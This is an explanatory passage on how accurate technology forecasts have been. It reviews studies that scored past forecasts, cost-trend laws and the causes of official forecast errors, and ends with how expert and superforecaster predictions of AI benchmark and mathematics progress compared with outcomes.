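Two of the samples come from the same American consultancy. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored about 300 forecasts for the Pentagon's research office. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), by a co-author of that study, was written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It scored forecasts made at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 reports by bodies such as the UN and NASA, and covered populations and economies as well as technology.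 *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) used predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) used the 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in a 1967 book as "very likely" by 2000.

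| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Technology ready by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Albright | 100 | Good average rating from eight judges | About 45% |

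The rates differ partly because the studies define success differently. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds only if the event happens between 1997 and 2003, so it fails if the event happens before 1997. Kott and Perconti set no such limit and counted a technology as ready if, by 2020, anyone in the world had tested a finished system, put it on sale or used it experimentally.

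Success rates also depend on which documents are sampled. For technology alone, Mullins found a success rate of 37% at ten years or more, against 14% in the earlier study, although the same firm scored both by the same rule. Scorers also have to decide what old forecasts meant. Mullins could check only 435 of 761 usable forecasts, and about four in ten of those needed at least moderate interpretation. Hines, who runs a university programme in foresight, regraded Kahn and Wiener's list alone and judged that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% had come close, so a lenient grader could have reported a success rate of nearly three-quarters.

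Fye and colleagues found that government documents were about as successful as other sources of forecasts but needed more interpretation.

These studies do not measure adoption directly. Most score whether something happened, and sometimes when, so they cannot be used to calculate an error ratio. For example, Kott and Perconti includes a prediction that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Most assessors rated it entirely true, but an army deciding how many crews to train would need to know how many such weapons there are. The same paper describes an exception, TechCast, a project that forecasts the year in which a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. It reports average errors of +3 to −1 years at a ten-year horizon, but apparently relies on experts' opinions, rather than counts, to decide when a technology has reached 30%.

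### Which way the errors lean

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts predicted events too late as often as too early, and Mullins found the same balance at longer horizons. But a timing error can be calculated only for an event that has happened, which excludes forecasts such as Kahn and Wiener's prediction of human hibernation. In the Mullins sample, the predicted event had happened for 236 of the 423 forecasts left after removing outliers.

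Leaving out such failures hides how optimistic the forecasts were. More than half of Kahn and Wiener's innovations did not arrive by 2000, though they seem to have expected nearly all of them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, quotes their remark that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". The wording is ambiguous, but *The Year 2000* also has a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, some with odds as good as five to one, or 83%, so those on the main list should have been likelier than that.

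Because the samples consist of forecasts, they also leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own study, since failing to foresee a weapon can be as harmful as expecting one that never appears.

The samples therefore suggest discounting confident predictions that a particular invention will exist by a given date, but they give no reason to adjust every forecast up or down by a fixed amount.

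### What the samples say about horizon and method

Mullins found that forecasts more than 20 years ahead succeeded as often as forecasts ten years ahead. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the 30% rule gives a forecast ten years ahead a margin of three years each way and one 30 years ahead a margin of nine. Longer forecasts are easier to get right by luck. Mullins compared every group with a single success rate for random guessing, 21%, but an appendix also gives the rate for each horizon:

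| Horizon | Actual success rate | Success rate from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 33% | 13–22% |
| 21–36 years | 36% | 23–38% |

Forecasts ten years ahead succeeded almost three times as often as guesses based on the assumption that an event is equally likely in any year of a 59-year span. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead may have done little better than these guesses. The assumption is crude, but the comparison fits the earlier finding that longer-range forecasts are less accurate.

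Success rates in the Mullins sample varied more by forecasting method than by time horizon. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, computer models 38%, scenarios 30% and expert judgement 16%. Mullins concluded that every method beat guessing, but the statistical test could show only whether a method was worse than guessing, and expert judgement scored slightly below the 21% benchmark for guessing.

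The gap between trend forecasts and expert forecasts is also hard to interpret, because each kind came from only a few documents. Half of the trend forecasts were UN projections of urban and rural populations, which change slowly. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Its panel predicted, for example, that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka, which fits that description, had existed since 1942. Either the panel meant something else or the forecast was worthless, and in both cases it is weak evidence of how well experts forecast in general.

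Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. The later sample contradicts their conclusion about experts. Only about a third of its expert forecasts had come true at all, whether or not on the predicted date, compared with two-thirds of its trend forecasts.

The results are more consistent across samples on how accuracy varies by subject. Albright found that about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50% in any other field. Kott and Perconti gave forecasts about sensing, command and electronic warfare an average score of 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles 0.65. Forecasts about computers and robots also did better than others in the 2013 study, but its data could not show why. Albright suggests looking for technologies with sustained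 trends, where falling costs let more people experiment, which keeps the trend going.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as a prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use the name for any steady percentage fall in the cost of a technology. If the cost falls by a fraction d each year, then:

future cost = cost today × (1 − d)^(number of years)

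Wright's law instead counts doublings of cumulative production, each of which cuts the cost by a fraction L. Suppose a battery pack costs $100 today. Its cost has been falling by 10% a year, and cumulative production has been doubling every two years. Two years of 10% cuts leave 81% of the cost, so L is 19%. The two rules then give these costs in ten years:

| Doublings of cumulative production in ten years | Moore's law | Wright's law |
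|---|---|---|
| 5, as in the past | $35 | $35 |
| 2, because demand slows | $35 | $66 |
| 8, because demand speeds up | $35 | $19 |

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six rules for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies. They applied each rule to the data available at past dates and compared its forecasts with the costs later recorded. Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, did best, with Moore's law, which ties cost to time, close behind. The two laws agree as long as production keeps growing at its old rate, and production of nearly all the technologies had grown roughly exponentially. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it.

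Such tests give Wright's law production figures that a real forecaster wouldn't have. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested the law on 51 products, using the production that later took place for each forecast. A ministry forecasting adoption doesn't know future production, because that is much of what it is trying to forecast. *From Sputnik to Starship*, for instance, projects that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040, but this depends on the mass launched continuing to grow by 13.3% a year, its average rate since 2010.

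A subsidy that raises production will lower costs only if making more units makes them cheaper. If prices fall for other reasons and people buy more as a result, the same curve appears in the data, but the subsidy won't lower costs. Lafond and colleagues set this problem aside.

### How far past trends can be trusted

*How predictable is technological progress?* tested Moore's law on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. Farmer and Lafond took six consecutive years of costs, calculated the average yearly change and extended it for up to 20 years. They repeated this for every possible starting year and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

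They also derived a formula for how large the errors should be. In its simplest form:

expected squared error = K² × (h + h²/m)

The error is the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost. K measures how much the yearly change varies around its average, h is the horizon in years, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term, h, grows because random shocks add up. The second, h²/m, grows faster because a small mistake in the estimated trend compounds every year.

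Suppose K is 0.1, the trend is estimated from five yearly changes and the horizon is ten years. The expected squared error is 0.01 × (10 + 20) = 0.3, so the typical error is 0.55, or a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. Using 20 yearly changes reduces the factor to about 1.5. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because unusually good or bad years tend to come in runs. Doubling the squared error raises the factor for five yearly changes to about 2.2.

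With this correction, the formula matched the actual errors well at nearly every horizon up to 20 years. Forecasters who use it can therefore publish a range with a tested probability, which the EIA's low and high cases lacked. The errors showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than the trends implied, although few records were long enough to test this.

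The technologies that improved fastest were also the least predictable. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year but varied widely around that trend, while the cost of American milk fell by about 2% a year and stayed close to its trend. Forecasters may therefore correctly predict that a computing capability will arrive but be far off on its price in a given year.

### Experts against cost models

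Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested versions of Moore's and Wright's laws against expert judgement in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They used these models to forecast the 2019 costs of six energy technologies from various past years, then compared the results with ranges that experts had given in surveys. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, a research centre involved in the work.

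Both methods were too pessimistic, however. Their central forecasts were higher than the actual costs of five of the six technologies. The researchers attribute this to changes across the energy sector, driven by policy and markets, which would have lowered the costs of the six technologies together, so the six results are not independent tests. The longest forecast covered only ten years, and the researchers warn against concluding that models are generally more accurate than experts.

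*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that wind power costs fell much more in five years than specialists had predicted in 2015. In 2020, experts expected wind power in 2050 to cost half of what the 2015 survey had predicted.

Experts may be more useful for rating how complex a technology's design is and how much each project must be customised. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which analysts use these ratings to find similar older technologies and look up how quickly their costs fell. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, 83–100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs. The method lets forecasters use Wright's law before a technology has much history of its own, although three technologies that all became cheaper are an easy test.

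### Where extrapolation fails

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, Brazilian ethanol and nuclear power. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they decided which to remove using each technology's full record, so they excluded nuclear power on evidence that a forecaster in 1970 could not have had.

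American nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive over the period studied, so anyone who assumed that reactors would get cheaper with experience, as most manufactured goods do, would have been wrong about the direction. Extending nuclear power's own cost trend would have given a better warning, but reactors took so long to build that few final costs were known when planners made their forecasts in the early 1970s. *How predictable is technological progress?* notes that for decades experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Extending the growth in nuclear capacity would have been even less accurate, since it implied more than 50,000 GW by 2000.

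Wright's law can also give widely different projections for one technology, depending on whose production counts as experience, as *The structure of technological learning* shows for machines that make hydrogen from water. Suppose makers have built 1 GW of a new design, the whole industry has built 8 GW, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 20%. If makers learn only from their own design, building another 1 GW is a full doubling and cuts the cost by 20%. If they learn from the whole industry, it is about a sixth of a doubling and cuts the cost by 4%. Both assumptions are defensible, and early data seldom show which is right.

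Adoption is harder to extrapolate than cost. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* points out that growth in products such as heat pumps depends on many non-technical factors that vary by country, and is especially uncertain when there are only a few years of data. The tests of Moore's and Wright's laws score only cost forecasts. A ministry with ten years of prices for a factory-made product can reasonably use either law to forecast its cost, with a range based on past errors. It still needs a separate forecast of how many people will buy the product at that price, and how soon anyone will be allowed to sell or install it.

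## Why official forecasts miss

A ministry can allow for past errors by publishing wider ranges. But to move its central forecast up or down, it has to know what caused the errors, because some of the proposed causes should make forecasts too high, some too low, and others could do either.

### Interest and optimism

Where a sponsor wants many users, strategic misrepresentation (which is deliberate) and optimism bias (which is sincere) both make the forecast too high.

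The best evidence comes from transport. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2013), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, compared forecasts with first-year traffic on 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries. Excluding two unusual German lines, rail forecasts were on average 106% above actual traffic, and more than nine in ten were too high. Including those lines lowers the average overestimate to 65%. Half the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but about as many were too low as too high. Sponsors of rail lines usually compete harder for money than sponsors of roads, so a motive to inflate demand would explain the difference. Politicians who want to move people from cars to trains may also prefer forecasts of high rail use.

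For 234 projects, the researchers also collected the reasons managers and other researchers gave for the errors. Deliberate slanting of forecasts ranked second among the reasons for rail but was not among the main reasons for roads. People interviewed in Britain for *Survival of the Unfittest* generally considered consultants professional and honest. But one project manager described "a grey zone" in which consultants had a financial incentive to keep a doubtful project alive, and consultants said clients had asked them to focus on benefits.

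Consultancies' "best case" figures for technology, such as PwC's 900,000 British drones or McKinsey's "up to" 15% of new cars, could mislead without any dishonesty if readers forget that they are the top of a range. The transport interviews do not show that technology consultancies skew their numbers, although they sell to similar clients.

Inflated forecasts are weaker evidence of deceit than they look. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that choosing projects by their forecasts produces the same pattern even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose ten cities each propose a line that would carry 50,000 passengers a day. Five forecast 40,000 and five forecast 60,000, so the forecasts are right on average. If the ministry funds the five highest, every line it builds will disappoint. In symbols, with Y as the forecast and X as the outcome:

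average of (Y − X) over all proposals = 0, but average of (Y − X) over funded proposals > 0

The effect could be large. Suppose honest forecasts typically miss by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which is roughly how widely the road forecasts scatter. If all the proposed lines would attract equal traffic and the ministry funds the 10% with the highest forecasts, the forecasts for the funded lines will be about double the actual traffic. Real proposals differ in merit, and ministries also consider cost and politics, so the true effect is probably smaller. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception occurs but argue that a lopsided set of errors can't prove it. The admissions in interviews are therefore better evidence.

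Early cost estimates for Swedish infrastructure projects have been too low on average, even though the agency that made them had no particular incentive to keep them low. Outside promoters did have such an incentive. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024), average estimates rose by almost 60% between a project's first appearance in the national plan and the point when it was ready to build. A minority of projects caused most of this increase, and half rose by 20% or less. After the final go-ahead, costs rose by only 4% on average. Eliasson concludes that nobody knows whether optimism bias is an important cause.

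Optimism is hard to isolate because people don't notice it in themselves. Flyvbjerg observes that forecasters seldom mention it when asked why they were wrong, and that most experiments demonstrating it used students doing simple tasks. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013) adds that "optimism" adopted because it is advantageous is deception. NASA's Apollo programme is a clearer example of sincere optimism. Its engineers estimated $10 billion, assuming everything would work, then raised the figure to $13 billion when their superiors objected. NASA's leaders asked Congress for $20 billion, and the programme came in on budget.

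The IAEA has an official interest in nuclear growth because its founding statute commits it to enlarging the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. Its 1975 forecast for 2000 was ten times too high, which is consistent with that interest. But the mandate has stayed the same since 1957 while the errors have shrunk and grown again, so the mandate can't explain those changes. In 2005 the EIA, which has no such mandate, also forecast too much nuclear growth.

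Some forecasts went against the interests of the people who made them. The FAA wrote its 2026 drone forecast in support of an executive order called "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", yet it reported that commercial registrations may have peaked and that the hobby fleet had shrunk by 11% in a year. Even large transport projects sometimes beat their forecasts. The benefits of Denmark's Great Belt bridge were 90% higher than planners expected, according to ENR's *Study*.

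### Frozen policy

Many agencies assume current rules will stay in force. The FAA leaves proposed rules and bills out of its drone forecasts "until they are promulgated or enacted". This practice is easy to defend, because guessing which bills will pass would require an agency to make political predictions.

Leaving a proposed rule out of a forecast can turn the base case into an extreme one. Suppose a proposed rule would raise drone deliveries from 1 million to 5 million a year and has a 60% chance of being adopted. The expected number is 3.4 million deliveries, but a forecast that ignores the rule gives 1 million, the lower of the two possible outcomes. The agency could avoid this by publishing forecasts with and without the rule, along with the probability that it will be adopted.

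The direction of the error depends on what governments do next. Forecasts are too low if lawmakers keep renewing a subsidy that was due to expire, as Congress did for American wind power, or if regulators relax a restriction. The EIA's 1994 nuclear forecast was also too low, because it assumed that reactors would close when their licences expired. Forecasts are too high if a government withdraws support, as may happen with the IEA's earlier projections for electric cars in the United States.

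In 2016, the FAA forecast that 2.7 million commercial drones would be sold in 2020, which was almost 30 times too high. The FAA assumed that the existing limits on flying would continue, but that can't explain the error because it should have made the forecast cautious.

### Flattened growth

Some forecasters cap a technology's share in their models or assume that its recent growth will fade. These choices make forecasts too low during a boom. The IEA's solar projections are the best-documented example.

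The same thing happened with forecasts of Danish road traffic. Traffic fell during the oil crises of the 1970s, and forecasters recalibrated their models as if the fall would last, but traffic boomed in the 1980s. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the typical error in Danish road forecasts rose from 3% to 55% in about ten years. They call this "assumption drag", which means keeping an assumption after the data have contradicted it.

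Agencies also have institutional reasons to be slow. Göke and colleagues argue that government scenarios need broad acceptance, so they follow the political consensus and avoid novelty. Other researchers then use these scenarios as inputs to make their own work look credible. Some researchers avoided citing an environmental group's scenario because it would not "look serious", although they did not question its quality. If several forecasters copy an official assumption, their agreement is not independent evidence that it is right.

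Forecasters can assume a slowdown and still overestimate adoption. In 1975, Goodman and Krymm assumed a severe slowdown for nuclear power, but their forecast was far too high.

### Demonstration taken for deployment

A working prototype shows that a machine can do its job in at least one setting. Before many people can use it, engineers have to handle rare situations, insurers and courts have to decide who pays for accidents, regulators have to issue permits, and builders have to finish on time. A forecaster who leaves out these steps will predict too much adoption too soon.

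The American nuclear forecasts of 1967 show how limited experience and misleading prices can make forecasts miss. A review published that year in Resources, an American policy magazine, records 16 working plants with an average capacity of about 175 megawatts. Utilities were by then ordering plants of about 900 megawatts, five times the size of anything they had much experience of running. The review warned that nobody yet had enough experience to confirm the expected costs. General Electric had sold early stations at fixed prices that turned out to be too low, which made nuclear power look cheaper than it was.

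The US Atomic Energy Commission kept raising its forecast of nuclear capacity in 1980 as reactor orders came in, and the top of each range tended to become the bottom of the next. By 1967 the range was 120 to 170 GW.

In late 1967, US nuclear plants that were running, under construction or announced totaled about 58 GW. If the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had counted only those plants, its forecast would have been less than 20% above the capacity the country had at the start of 1979. The AEC also assumed that new orders would keep arriving at an untested pace.

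Experience with an easier version of a technology can similarly mislead planners. Flyvbjerg describes how Hong Kong's rail company, which was good at building ordinary lines, based the plan for its first high-speed line on that experience. The new line was harder to build, and it ran late and over budget.

Forecasters who allow for these obstacles can instead overestimate how long adoption will take. Rodney Brooks gave great weight to the gap between demonstrations and products, and his earliest date for a flexible driverless taxi service was about eight years too late.

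### Wrong surroundings

A forecast of one technology's adoption depends on other forecasts, such as those for electricity demand, gas prices and borrowing costs. An error in any of these can make the adoption forecast too high or too low, and it affects the forecasts for every technology in the same model.

Interest rates matter most for technologies where nearly all the money is spent at the start, such as nuclear, wind and solar power. Repaying $5 billion over 30 years costs about $325 million a year at 5% interest and $530 million at 10%. A forecaster who gets the engineering right but expects 5% when the rate turns out to be 10% will underestimate the yearly cost by nearly 40%, and will probably overestimate how many plants utilities build.

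Overestimated electricity demand was the largest source of error in nuclear forecasts, accounting for roughly half of the error in the AEC's most accurate forecast for 2000. The mistake spread because energy modellers relied on official economic forecasts. Göke and colleagues describe how environmentalists who opposed nuclear power in several European countries built their own models, which assumed constant demand. These forecasts proved much more accurate, although the environmentalists had as much stake in the results as the industry did.

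Road forecasts suggest that errors of this kind need not be mostly too high or mostly too low. Traffic was more than 20% below the forecast on 21% of the roads and more than 20% above it on 28%. The most commonly given reasons for the errors were old or incomplete data on how many trips people make, and development plans that builders did not follow.

The IEA's solar forecasts do not fit this explanation, because the agency was largely right about total energy demand but still forecast far too little solar power.

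### Feedback

Publishing a forecast can change what happens. The forecast can be self-fulfilling, perhaps because it persuades companies to invest. It can also be self-defeating, as when a warning of power cuts prompts a government to build enough power stations to prevent them.

The French nuclear power plan is the best example of a forecast that helped make itself true, because the state power company promoted electric heating. Without that campaign, the planners would have overestimated electricity use by even more, so the published error understates how wrong they were.

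Göke and colleagues suggest that the IEA's low projections discouraged investment in solar power. If so, actual installations ended up slightly closer to the projections than they otherwise would have been. The effect can't have been very strong, since solar installations still grew many times faster than the agency expected.

Disagreement among forecasts may also contribute to their errors. Germany aimed for renewables to supply 65% of its electricity by 2030, while its policies pointed to about 55% and some groups called for 100%. Göke and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discouraged investment in renewables and in related technologies such as storage.

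Acting on a forecast does not always make it come true. The planners of Bangkok's $2 billion Skytrain expected 2.5 times as many passengers as it got, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues. They sized the system for that number, and the city ended up with platforms longer than its trains and a depot full of unused carriages.

Forecasts can also influence the adoption they predict. This feedback is the hardest cause of error to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the forecast. It also makes accuracy weaker evidence of skill, since a powerful agency can be right partly because people believed its forecast and acted on it.

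### The technology or the forecaster

Forecasters with different stakes in a technology often miss in the same direction, which suggests that self-interest is not the main cause of error. Greenpeace wanted solar power to grow and the IEA had no obvious stake in it, yet both expected too little growth. The IAEA and the EIA both expected too much nuclear growth after 2005.

A forecaster's interest in a high number can raise its forecast, but that does not mean the forecast is too high. The Uranium Institute's forecast of nuclear capacity for 2020, for example, was higher than the EIA's and also more accurate.

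The alternative is to explain the errors by the traits of the technology. For each of the six technologies with the clearest records, the table lists three traits, the usual forecast error, and what the main forecasters stood to gain.

| Technology | Small units made in factories | Approval case by case | Serious danger to others | Forecasters' interest | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | No | Yes | Yes | High numbers | Too high, except in the 1990s |
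| Self-driving cars | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably high numbers | Too high or too early |
| Solar power | Yes | Only for large sites | No | None obvious | Too low |
| Wind power | Partly | Yes | No | None obvious | Too low |
| Commercial drones | Yes | No | Slight | None obvious | Mostly too low since 2017 |
| British rural broadband take-up | No | No | No | Low numbers | Too low |

One possible rule is that forecasts are too low for small, factory-made products and too high for everything else. If wind turbines count as factory-made, this rule fits four of the six technologies, all but self-driving cars and broadband. A rule based on approval fits all except wind. A rule based on danger to others fits all six if small drones count as safe. A rule based on the forecasters' interest is right for three technologies and gives no answer for the other three.

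A technology's traits therefore explain the misses somewhat better than the forecaster's incentives do, mainly because they can be used to predict errors even when the forecaster has nothing to gain. The need for approval and the level of danger should matter because one accident can stop a nuclear or robotaxi programme in many places at once, while a faulty solar panel affects one roof.

Size seems to matter more for cost than for demand. In Flyvbjerg's averages for eight types of construction project, every type cost more than planned, from 24% more for roads to 96% more for dams. Benefits were only 66% of the forecast for rail, but 94% for power plants and 99% for buildings. Large projects therefore don't always attract fewer users than expected. They are more likely to miss an adoption forecast because they cost too much or finish late.

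Several cases don't fit the pattern these traits predict. Roads and railways are both large and both need permission, but only the rail forecasts were consistently too high. The sponsors' interests explain this difference better. Neither traits nor interests explain the FAA's opposite errors for commercial and hobby drones in 2017, since the machines and the forecaster were much the same. Elder and colleagues list hydrogen, biofuels and carbon capture as technologies that models may have favoured too much, even though factories can build modest-sized machines for producing hydrogen. They blame missing infrastructure, competition for land and public opposition, which a rule based on unit size would not account for.

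With only six technologies, a coin toss would match at least five of the errors about one time in nine, and someone who tried three unrelated traits would have a nearly 30% chance of finding at least one that matched as well. The evidence is even weaker because the labels in the table were chosen after the outcomes were known, and some technologies could easily have been given the opposite label.

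A fair test of why forecasts miss requires classifying technologies before the outcomes are known, which is still possible for two current forecasts. Manufacturers hope to build small modular reactors and air taxis largely in factories, but regulators must approve both, and both could endanger the public. The IAEA's 2026 projection for small reactors and the FAA's 2026 forecast for air taxis should prove too low if unit size matters most, and too high if approval and danger matter more.

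## How official and expert AI projections have done so far

Many AI forecasts can already be checked because they covered test scores only a few years ahead and business use only months ahead. Most forecasts that give a number and a date for AI capabilities come from surveys and tournaments, not from public bodies. The main official figures cover AI use and come from a US Census Bureau survey that asks businesses whether they expect to be using AI within six months.

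Evidence so far supports the common view that forecasters underestimate what AI will be able to do, but there isn't much support for the view that they overestimate how widely people will use it. Broad panels of experts have mostly underestimated AI's abilities since 2021. Businesses' expectations of their own AI use were somewhat too high at first but have since been close, and AI companies' revenue has beaten almost every forecast. The best example of overestimated adoption is driverless cars, which have spread far more slowly than forecast.

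### Test scores and mathematics

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. Several questions asked how well AI would score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. MATH contains competition mathematics, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. Another question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what happened:

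| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Events with a 9% probability sometimes happen, so one surprise proves little. But if the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the specialists' about one in 500. These odds exaggerate how badly the forecasters did, because the same advances in language models lay behind all four outcomes. The organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, a strength that the famous solar and nuclear cases lack.

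The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram, but it cost $7.50.

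Across the 38 questions that had come due, individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming no change or assuming that the current trend would continue. Those assumptions were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that barely moved. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

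Both AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier experiment, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected their forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and on tests such as MATH the real score was higher than almost anything they had considered likely.

Forecasters did better in a tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus ran with the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, from December 2018 to December 2019. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), participants made 2,700 predictions and had an average Brier score of 0.146. A Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25, and someone who always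 puts 62% on the right answer scores about 0.144. The forecasters therefore showed some skill, but not a great deal. Many of the questions were still open when the score was published, and a Brier score doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

The largest miss was in research mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, about 28 years before that median forecast, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Its AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). Todd, who writes about AI and had expected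 faster progress than most people, had given only a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey of AI researchers, discussed whether they could foresee progress at all. It noted that political experts had done worse than crude extrapolation, but argued that AI might be easier to predict because computing has followed regular trends and because averaging many people's guesses improves accuracy. Averaging cancels out errors in different directions, but it can't help when most of the experts are wrong in the same direction, as they were about mathematics.

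Later panels had more evidence of rapid progress but still underestimated it. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular expert panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

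The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and the experts' 14% means about two. The best models before GPT-5.2 had each solved only one, although together they had solved three different ones. A few lucky attempts could change the score a lot. But Todd gives a figure of 53% for the end of 2025, so the forecasts look too low by his count as well.

AI also progressed faster than the panel expected on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the longest software tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. In April and May 2026, the median expert forecast that this would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a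 result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Most of the growth that the experts expected by December had therefore already happened.

### Who came closest

People who already expected very fast progress made the best short-range forecasts. For the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, 421 people predicted what would happen in 2025. They mostly came from the site's newsletter and its followers on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

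| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% | 1.09 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% | 0.76 |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 0.83 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |

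These are good forecasts, though the ratio for SWE-Bench Verified understates the overestimate. The best score had already reached 71.7% around the time of the survey, so forecasters expected a gain of about 16 points, but the score rose by only 9.

Todd also forecast the FrontierMath score in August 2025. He expected 32% by the end of 2026, which he says was higher than most of the expert panel expected, but the score had reached 94% by September 2026. The newsletter readers had less evidence, but they correctly predicted 40% by the end of 2025. Unless the two surveys scored the test differently, who was asked affected accuracy more than how recently they were asked.

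Some forecasts, however, were too aggressive. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then rapidly becoming superhuman. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, later raising this estimate to about 75%. At those speeds, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 to 18 months. Todd estimates the pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. He also found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

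In that self-assessment, Lifland and Kokotajlo report that progress on METR's measure ran at 1.04 times the pace of the scenario's central model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. The second number is the fairer score of the forecast because it uses the curve that readers saw.

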